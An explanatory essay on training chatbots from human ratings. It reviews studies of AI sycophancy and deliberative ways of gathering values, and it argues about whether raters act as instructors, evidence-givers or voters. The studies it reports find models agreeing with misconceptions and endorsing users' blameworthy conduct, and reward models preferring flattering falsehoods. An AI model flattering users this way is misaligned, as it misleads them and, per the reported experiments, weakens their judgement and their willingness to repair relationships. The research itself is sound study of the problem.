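To find out whether ratings could be responsible, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from helpfulness ratings Anthropic collected in 2022. GPT-4 described each pair of replies by 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.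 Raters also tended to prefer truthful replies.

In another experiment, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a reply that convincingly agreed with the user higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply scored higher 45% of the time. The test favoured the false replies, because the researchers had generated 4,096 attempts at each one and kept the attempt that a reward model scored highest.

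Five people also judged each pair and usually chose the truthful explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The misconceptions weren't their own, so a wish for flattery can't easily explain their errors. More likely, they could not tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth without looking it up, and Sharma and colleagues had not let them use the internet. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not correct these errors.

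Ratings did not explain all the sycophancy in the finished assistants either. Reinforcement learning increased some forms of it in Claude 2, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

A newer study suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker and more variable than the early work implied. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user in three sets of human ratings: Anthropic's; those from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on replies to their own questions; and Community Alignment, the five-country dataset described earlier.

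| Source of ratings | Preferred reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was reasonable, because it appeared where the user's claim was valid.

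When the user made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, raters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in Anthropic's data. In Community Alignment, raters favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues think that the rating task helps explain these differences. Chatbot Arena's voters were choosing the reply they liked best, whereas Community Alignment was designed to study people's values. Another possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters were often judging replies to their own claims, and people find it easier to approve of a correction when somebody else receives it. If so, ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are riskier training data than paid raters' choices, at least for questions about the user's own conduct. The study can't confirm this, because the datasets also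 differ in their prompts, models and populations.

In this study, a language model judged which moral claims were invalid, following the researchers' definitions. On 299 examples, its judgements of whether a reply agreed inappropriately matched the majority view of three of the study's authors 92% of the time. That is good evidence that it applied their standard, but people with other moral views might label the claims differently.

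The same study also found other causes of inappropriate agreement. When the researchers gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. They had not retrained the models, so new ratings did not cause the increase.

### What flattering answers did to people's judgement

Sycophancy would be a minor fault if people merely enjoyed the flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined whether it also affects how people see their own conduct.

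The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed users' actions far more often than human advisers did. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts on which the forum had blamed the writer. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

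The figure for general advice is also limited because it covers only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's action. For the median model, that was 885 of 3,027 replies, or about 29%. The researchers report that other ways of counting gave the same pattern.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated how right they had been, and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

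| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, flattering reply compared with critical one | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with replies in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Participant's own conflict, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

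Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live experiment, they also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

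The size of these effects depends on the comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the study's preprint that they told one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unacceptable. The experiment can't establish how either version would compare with balanced advice or no advice.

Nobody knew who had been at fault in the disputes discussed in the live conversations. The researchers assigned praise or condemnation at random, so some people who became surer of themselves may have been right. The imagined disputes provide firmer evidence of worse judgement, if one accepts the verdict of the Reddit users. Those users belong to one online community, although judgements from a separate group of online workers led to similar conclusions.

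In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people each discussed a personal problem with three chatbots, without knowing which was which. One was flattering, one was challenging, and one was neutral, presenting several perspectives without taking sides. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% picked the flattering one, compared with the one third expected by chance.

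Participants' reasons for choosing a chatbot are more informative than the percentage who chose each one. People who chose the flattering chatbot were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A single approval rating would have combined feeling understood with getting good advice, even though participants distinguished between the two.

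The team also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters. Participants with the flattering chatbot felt more understood by it over time, and kept rating its conversations as more helpful than the other groups rated theirs. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Their preference for flattery did not go away with time alone, so developers who collect ratings later may not get better judgements.

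Other results were more reassuring. The flattering chatbot did not make people less intellectually humble than the neutral one did. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Part of the large effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from condemnation making people doubt themselves. But they also observed that people often read neutral replies as approval, so a neutral chatbot may flatter some users by accident.

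The most direct challenge comes from economics. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then were randomly assigned to talk to an ordinary chatbot, one told to be more sycophantic, or none.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. But participants who used it moved away from their initial leanings, so people who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. On questions with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further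 apart.

Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the benefit but didn't leave people further apart than having no chatbot. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that raters would not keep rewarding more flattery.

These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. A chatbot can add useful facts to a decision about shares while flattering the investor. In a quarrel, the missing information is often what the other person thinks and feels, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention that person. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared a sycophantic chatbot with an even more sycophantic one, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared praise with disapproval. People may want some validation, but not as much as possible.

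None of these experiments directly measured the gap in the Sunday dinner example, because none asked people to reconsider their rating of a particular answer after hearing the other side. Waiting alone may not be enough, because users are unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happens, according to research by Noshin and colleagues cited in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026). A developer could ask users to rate advice immediately, and again a week later after reading the other person's account of the quarrel. A second group would also rate the advice twice, a week apart, but without reading that account. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the information from the effect of time.

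### Asking the public for principles

Some developers and researchers have tried to collect better judgements by asking people for principles or reasons instead of quick reactions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

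Polis sorts participants into groups by how they vote. The team kept statements that had support across the groups, turned them into a constitution, and trained a model on it. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. This model showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution on a test covering nine social categories, and the two performed about equally well at language and mathematics.

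Participants had time to think about general rules without a flattering answer in front of them. But they received no briefing on how such rules affect a model, and Polis does not let people reply to one another. The process was designed to find agreement, and it did not test whether anyone's judgement became better informed.

Requiring agreement across groups would stop the town's majority from writing its prejudice into the constitution, provided that Polis recognised the 200 as a group. But the same rule would also block a statement that the swimming pool must admit everyone, because the majority opposed it.

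In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to identify wisdom as well as agreement. They recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans and deliberately chose three divisive questions, including one from a girl seeking advice about an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about how an AI should respond and the experiences behind that view, then summarised the value that seemed to matter most to the participant.

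Participants next read short stories about someone who had moved from one value to another, and judged whether the person had become wiser. Their judgements form a "moral graph", in which each arrow points from one value to another that participants consider wiser in a given situation. A value's standing depends on the arrows pointing to it rather than on how many people first proposed it.

For instance, most people might at first say that the sister should keep the peace. But if many of them agreed that someone who moved from keeping the peace to protecting an excluded brother had grown wiser, protecting him would rank higher. Ranking values this way comes closer than a thumbs-up to measuring what people would endorse on reflection.

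Afterwards, 89% of participants felt that the process had represented them well, and about as many considered the resulting graph fair even if it did not rank their own value as the wisest. The researchers also report that values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest. These results are encouraging, but satisfaction and votes can't establish that the values were wiser. A participant might call a change wise because the story, which a language model had written, made it sound appealing. The study also did not test how a model trained on these values would behave.

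After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. In August 2025 it published *Collective alignment*, a survey of more than 1,000 people from many countries, who ranked possible answers to value-laden prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It found that participants largely agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they did not.

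Participants gave their views individually, with no organised discussion or presentation of evidence. Their survey answers explain their opinions better than a thumbs-up would, but give little indication of how those opinions would change if participants heard an opposing case. OpenAI also decided which disagreements justified a change.

### Discussion, mediation and briefing

Other projects let people respond to opposing reasons. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind describe the "Habermas Machine" in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his work on public discussion. More than 5,700 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments, mostly in small groups discussing public policy.

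Each member first writes an opinion. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a reward model predicts how every member would rank them. A voting rule picks the draft with the best predicted support. Members then write criticisms, and the system produces a revised statement in the same way.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their opinions were less divided after the process. The revised statements incorporated dissenting members' objections while keeping to the majority's position. But the machine selects statements by predicted approval, as RLHF does, and it doesn't check facts. If all the members share a false belief, a statement that repeats it may please them most. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the process increases agreement, but weak evidence that it leads to better-informed judgement.

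Deliberative polls put more emphasis on information. Organisers survey a broad sample of people. Participants then read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small moderated groups, question experts, and answer the survey again in private. They do not have to reach a common decision.

In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab used this method to have 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discuss how chatbots should behave. By the end, majorities in each country accepted that chatbots could draw on a user's past conversations and act in human-like ways, provided users knew about it. Raters can't express a condition like this by giving a thumbs-up to a single friendly reply.

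Of these projects, Meta's came closest to considered judgement, because it gave participants information, time and opposing reasons. But what participants learned depended on which facts and experts the organisers chose. Meta also had a commercial interest in the answers, although Stanford's involvement gave the process some independence.

A larger body of research outside AI suggests that deliberation can change people's minds. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend and compared them with a control group that answered the same questions without attending. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, they report that Republicans and Democrats who attended moved closer together on many policies. The control group makes it more likely that the event, rather than news at the time, caused the change. But the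 comparison doesn't show whether participants moved because of the evidence or because they had spent a friendly weekend with their opponents.

### Conformity, framing and influence

Critics worry that discussion produces conformity instead of understanding. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Opinions within the groups also became more uniform, even when members stated them anonymously.

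A developer relying on the groups in Colorado Springs might have concluded that reflection strengthens opposition to civil unions. The groups in Boulder would have suggested the opposite. Deliberative polls reduce this risk by mixing people with different views and not asking for a joint verdict, but they can't remove it. In a random group of ten from the town with the swimming pool, eight members would typically belong to the majority, and the other two might decide it was safer to keep quiet.

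Developers can check for conformity by asking members for their reasons and surveying them again some months later, away from the group. They could also test members' factual knowledge before and after the discussion. If opinions converge while knowledge stays the same, members probably didn't come to agree because they were better informed.

Framing is harder to avoid, because somebody has to choose the questions. Participants in OpenAI's survey ranked answers the company had supplied. Polis allowed people to write their own statements, but moderators removed some, and Anthropic's researchers turned the rest into principles a model could use. In the moral-graph study, a language model summarised what people valued. Participants could correct its summary, but a fluent summary may convince people that it describes their view when it doesn't quite. Given the experiments on flattery, this risk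 is a reason to be cautious about letting chatbots interview people about their values.

Few of these exercises are known to have changed a model that the public uses. But in 2024 Anthropic added a principle about respecting disability rights to Claude's constitution, which it credited to its work with Polis, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec after the 2025 survey. Both changes were modest, and each company chose which suggestions to accept.

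Even a well-chosen principle has an effect only if training follows it. OpenAI acknowledges that its Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April 2025 update. But it had no release test for sycophancy, and users had given the new model good ratings.

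## Whether raters' approval counts as instruction, evidence or a vote

OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to ChatGPT even though users had rated the new model well. Whether it was entitled to overrule those ratings depends on what they were for. If users were helping OpenAI apply its own standards, the company could ignore any rating that didn't match those standards. If they were providing evidence about which answers were good, it needed a reason to distrust that evidence. If they were voting on how ChatGPT should behave, it overrode the result of their vote.

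Coyne calls these three roles extension, evidence and authority, and observes that developers rarely say which one they have in mind.

### One joke, four questions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about nuns to tell at her aunt's birthday party, and the developer wants to know whether the joke is too offensive. The developer could ask 100 raters four different questions. One would treat their approval as instruction, one as a vote, and two as evidence, because evidence can concern either a fact or a community's opinion.

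| Role | Question | Who should answer | What disagreement means | What counts as bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does this joke break our company's policy? | People who judge as the designers would | Some raters have misread the policy | Departing from the designers' view |
| Evidence about a fact | Would this joke hurt the aunt? | People with relevant knowledge | Some raters are mistaken | A shared error |
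| Evidence about a community | Would people in this country find the joke offensive? | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | The country is divided | A false picture of the country's opinion |
| Authority | Should the chatbot tell jokes like this? | A random or representative sample of the public | People want different things | An unfair share of influence |

Suppose 60 of 100 raters object to a joke and the designers see nothing wrong with it. If the raters are standing in for the designers, the designers can overrule the 60. If the ratings are evidence about the country, the finding is that 60% object, and recording only "offensive" would leave out the 40% who don't. If the ratings are votes, the 60 would normally win, because majority rule is the usual way to settle a disagreement.

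The last column follows from the others, and it determines what counts as bias. If most people in the country dislike nuns and object to the joke only because it makes nuns seem likeable, a survey that reports their objection is accurate. But the same ratings are biased if they are used as evidence of whether the joke would hurt anyone. Under extension, they are biased only if the designers don't share the dislike.

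The raters' role also determines how a developer should check the ratings. Close agreement is a good sign when raters are all aiming at one target, such as the company's policy or a fact. Coyne argues that agreement is the wrong test for the other two roles, since people sampled from a divided country should disagree.

The roles also call for different mixes of people. A representative sample of 100 might include two wheelchair users, which is the right number for a vote if 2% of the public use wheelchairs. But two is too few to find out whether the chatbot's plan for a day out would leave someone stranded at a railway station, because one person often notices dangers that another would miss.

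### Why some combinations defeat themselves

A developer might want raters who represent the public and also agree with the company. Coyne argues that extension and authority can't be combined this way, because raters' authority depends on their independence from the designers. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants object to the joke about nuns, and the company's screening test removes half of those 60. Of the 70 applicants who remain, 30 object, or 43%, so the objectors have become a minority before rating begins.

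Vague instructions cause a different problem. If a developer asks for "harmless" answers without saying by whose standard, half the raters might apply company policy and accept the joke, while the other half report public opinion and reject it. The resulting score of 50% measures neither company policy nor public opinion. Coyne thinks such confusion may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

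A company that screens and corrects its raters, then announces that its chatbot follows the public's values, makes the public appear responsible for decisions the company controlled. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", in which an organisation uses a technology to obscure its own responsibility.

Some of these roles can be combined. If designers decide to follow public opinion on offensive jokes, they should choose raters who can report that opinion, whatever the designers themselves think of the jokes. Evidence and authority can also support each other. The philosopher David Estlund argues that people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

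Coyne recommends training each quality separately and giving raters the role that suits it. Judging whether a dose of medicine is correct requires evidence about a fact, while judging whether a word is offensive requires evidence about a community. Designers can decide the chatbot's tone because the chatbot is their product, but representatives of the public may need to decide on political controversies.

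The question about Sunday dinner contains several of these tasks. How much the exclusion hurts the brother is a fact, while whether families expect grown children to stay out of their parents' guest list depends on community opinion. The designers can choose a gentle or a blunt tone. It is much harder to say who should decide whether the chatbot urges her to speak up. If that question has a right answer independent of anyone's opinion, ratings can be evidence of it. If reasonable people would keep disagreeing and nothing could settle the matter, the designers or the public have to choose. The developer can't learn from the ratings which of these is true. The developer must also decide how much each part counts towards the final score, and Coyne accepts that this raises the question of roles again.

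### When a majority is likely to be right

The best-known argument for trusting a majority as evidence is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and their errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

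With three raters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The chance rises from 60% for one rater to about 65% for three. With 101 raters, it reaches 98%:

| How often each rater is right | 1 rater | 3 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, with independent errors | 60% | 65% | 98% |
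| 45%, with independent errors | 45% | 43% | 16% |
| 70% on three quarters of questions, 30% on the rest | 60% | 64% | 75% |

In the second row, raters are slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so adding more of them makes the result worse.

The third row describes a more realistic group. Its raters are also right 60% of the time on average, but a quarter of the questions mislead most of them, perhaps because they all grew up with the same false belief. A group of 101 gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so even a million raters couldn't do better than 75%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a general version of this result, in which a group of any size can be no more reliable than the evidence and influences its members share.

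Keeping raters apart doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent, because two people who have never met may have read the same newspapers. The errors are independent only if we hold fixed everything the raters share, including any misleading newspaper story. But when there is such a story, most readers are likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore concludes that Condorcet's two assumptions, independence and competence, are almost never justified together.

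If a chatbot had been trained on American ratings in 1958, nearly all of its raters would have been wrong about interracial marriage, judged by the principle that people of every race may marry whom they choose. They would also have been wrong for related reasons. Letting them discuss the question would have given them even more influences in common, but it might still have helped if some of them had heard a good argument for the first time.

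The theorem also needs a standard of correctness that exists before the vote. A standard that a society has already worked out would be enough, even if no moral truths are independent of all human beings. But if "right" only means whatever the raters choose, the majority is right by definition and the theorem adds nothing.

### Why a reward model is not a jury

Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that raters, unlike jurors, do not all answer the same question. Each rater sees a few answers from an unlimited range, only a few raters see each answer, and the reward model must then score answers that nobody has rated. At OpenAI in 2022, most comparisons had one rater, so there was no majority on those.

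Condorcet's reasoning still applies to some extent. If the reward model learns from thousands of similar prompts, different raters' mistakes on different prompts can cancel out. But this depends on the model identifying which prompts are morally similar.

Suppose 100 users ask whether to interfere with their parents' guest lists. In 95 cases the parents just want a small dinner, and in five they are shunning one of their children. The raters correctly favour keeping quiet in the 95 cases and speaking up in the five. A reward model that doesn't distinguish between the two situations will score keeping quiet higher in all 100 cases, because 95 of the 100 verdicts favour it, and so will be wrong in five cases even though no rater made a mistake.

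Dai and Fleisig say that research on RLHF has focused almost entirely on how well reward models generalise and has neglected how to combine the views of people who disagree. The dinner example shows that a developer must solve both problems before treating a score as a group's verdict.

### Whether people recognise better advice than they could write

*Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares predicting people's moral judgements with predicting their answers in mathematics. A system that predicted people's mathematical answers perfectly would also repeat their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

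Defenders of approval training can reply that raters only have to choose between answers, not write them. Many people who couldn't write a wise letter to a grieving friend would recognize one. If the same is true of moral reasoning in general, a model could propose many answers, raters could pick the best, and repeated training on their choices could produce better advice than any rater would have given.

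Where majorities go wrong, raters' ability to recognize a good argument would correct the result only if it were strong enough to overcome their prejudice. If 96 of 100 raters in 1958 would themselves have told the mother to stay away from the wedding, at least 47 of them would have had to change their minds after reading a good case for going before a majority favored it.

Several studies have found that people prefer a model's moral advice to other people's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 286 American adults to compare ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was the best of those collected from 68 students on an introductory philosophy course.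 Participants weren't told that a computer had written any of the passages.

Raters judged GPT-4's passages more intelligent, trustworthy and fair than the students', but no more compassionate. On a scale from −10 (preferring GPT-4 in every pair) to +10 (preferring the students in every pair), the median overall score was −1.40, a consistent but modest lead for GPT-4. Its passages were also about 25% longer on average. A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference to style. In any case, hardly anyone disputes that armed robbery is wrong, so people could prefer GPT-4's explanation of it without learning anything about right and wrong.

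In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The two did not differ significantly in perceived nuance.

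Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, suggest caution about that result because GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns. Their pilot study used 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style would matter less. People who rated one piece of advice at a time found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. Other participants, who saw both and had to choose, picked GPT-4's 57% of the time.

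Much of that lead came from ordinary members of the public, who chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time. Business students were almost evenly split, at 51.3%. A small panel of clergy and academics chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made such choices, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The study is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 could write advice people found as useful as a respected columnist's, but it can't establish that experts preferred GPT-4's advice.

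In their main experiment, with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that approval also depended on whether the replies were labelled. Participants chose the human's reply 53.2% of the time when they could see who had written each one, and 46.3% of the time when the labels were hidden.

None of these studies could check whether the preferred advice was right, because nobody has an answer key for The Ethicist. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that people should be skeptical of such findings because the column's dilemmas are so difficult. People may prefer an explanation only because it is clear, confident or agreeable. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, researchers asked ChatGPT in slightly different words whether it was right to sacrifice one life to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it,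 and phrased both arguments well. The advice influenced people's judgement, although the two answers could not both be correct.

In a better test, the researchers would choose the questions and state their moral standard in advance. One group would write its own advice, and another would choose between equally polished arguments for each side. If the second group met the standard more often, then by that standard people would be recognising better advice than they could have written themselves.

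### Whether experts should count for more

If a developer wants evidence, it might do better to ask fewer people who know more. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time and ordinary raters 60%. If the raters' errors were independent, a majority vote of seventeen would match the expert. But if they shared false beliefs like those in the third row of the table, their majority could never be right more than 75% of the time, however many voted.

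This helps only if the developer can tell who the experts are. A pharmacist is qualified in a subject where others can check the answers. A moral philosopher has read more arguments than most people, but nobody can check whether her past verdicts were right. Experts in ethics also disagree with one another. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned to give medical advice from an ethicist's judgements about imagined cases. Because it needed a definite answer to each case, it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and its advice depended largely on the choice of ethicist.

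Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, consider giving more weight to experienced raters. They note that this would break a standard rule of democratic voting, under which the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. That rule might matter for a panel deciding how a chatbot should discuss abortion, though a panel of doctors checking doses doesn't need it. Estlund accepts that some people may judge political questions better than others. He still rejects rule by the competent, because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt and those left out could fairly object to being ruled by the rest.

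### What would give raters authority

Taking a job rating answers doesn't give anyone authority over the public. Coyne thinks a group of raters could have some authority if they were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer had agreed to follow their decisions. They would then act as a kind of "mini-legislature".

Paid raters have seldom met even the first condition, as earlier sections showed. It is also unclear which population they should represent when a chatbot is used around the world. A perfectly representative sample of Americans might have some claim to decide what an American public service tells people, but it has no claim to decide what a chatbot tells Malaysians.

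Legislators also know that they are making rules, but a rater who chooses the better of two replies may not realise that her choice will affect the advice strangers receive. A developer could tell her this and ask what the chatbot should be allowed to do. Even then, she couldn't foresee how a reward model would apply her choice to questions she had never read, whereas a juror knows which defendant will go to prison.

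Paid raters are accountable to the company that hires them, and the public can't question or dismiss them. The public can't dismiss jurors either, and ballots are secret to protect voters from pressure. But juries have other safeguards: the court selects jurors at random, they hear both sides in public, and a higher court can review the case. A developer could adopt similar safeguards by letting raters hear opposing arguments and publishing how it chose them, what it asked and which of their decisions it rejected.

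Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing raters the way governments select citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected elect representatives. Small children and animals would need someone to speak for them. Another proposal, jury learning, lets a developer decide which groups determine a system's verdicts and in what proportions. Coyne gives jury learning as an example of authority because it makes the choice of decision-makers explicit, but the developer who makes that choice keeps much of the power.

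Counting users' thumbs-up as votes would at least involve the people who receive the answers. But the people who use a chatbot most would cast the most votes, and people affected by its advice, such as the excluded brother, might have none.

### Whether a mistaken vote can bind

Suppose a developer assembles a fair sample of a country's adults, lets them hear opposing arguments and promises to follow their decision. They vote 55 to 45 that the chatbot should describe the debate over same-sex marriage without taking a side, but an engineer at the company thinks the majority is wrong.

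An outvoted member of an assembly still has a reason to comply with its decision, because someone had to decide, reasonable people disagreed, and the assembly gave each member an equal say. But the vote need not change her mind. People routinely obey laws they voted against while still arguing that the laws are mistaken.

A vote can decide what a chatbot does, but it can't settle facts. Coyne would also use authority to decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer, arguing that a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. This case is less convincing. An assembly might reasonably keep a chatbot out of political arguments, but who won an election is a matter of record, and a refusal could leave a user believing that nobody knows.

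Majority rule is also easier to accept for people who sometimes win. In the town with the swimming pool, votes on parking, parks and taxes might divide people differently each time, so most residents would often win. If every vote divided the town by religion, the minority of 200 would always lose and would have much less reason to accept the results, even if every count were honest. Coyne notes that some philosophers doubt majority rule altogether, and that small groups may deserve more influence than their numbers give them.

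### Which rights should limit the vote

The vote about the swimming pool suggests that a majority cannot use its authority to deny the minority equal standing. The 800 can claim authority over the 200 only because the vote treated all 1,000 as equals, and keeping the 200 out would reject that equality. However large the majority, a chatbot should therefore not tell the minority family that they don't belong at the pool, or withhold information that it gives to other residents. The assembly's decision to stay neutral on same-sex marriage does not cross this limit, provided the chatbot still tells gay and straight couples what the law allows.

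The same reasoning applies to people's safety. No majority should be able to have a chatbot give a minority false information about medicines or conceal from them that a building is on fire. People who lose a policy vote can still campaign to reverse it, whereas this kind of deception could kill them.

Many decisions don't need a public vote. A woman choosing whether to take her husband's surname can hear what his village expects and then decide for herself. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that friends who can't agree on a restaurant might do better to split into groups than to make a minority eat somewhere they really dislike. A majority has little claim to choose for everyone when a chatbot can give people different answers without harming anyone else.

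Somebody still has to write the rights. Yudkowsky expected to get at least three wrong if he wrote ten, and a developer might do no better. If the developer writes them alone, it is again extending its own judgement on the most important questions. It can reduce that risk by keeping the list short, publishing it before the vote, and including only protections that people would want if they didn't know which side they would be on.

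The 800 know which side they are on, so they may reject even that list. The developer would then have to overrule them on its own moral judgement and take responsibility for it. If it promises the town a binding vote on the pool without mentioning this limit and then refuses to carry out the result, the 800 can fairly complain that it misled them, even though it was right to let the family in.
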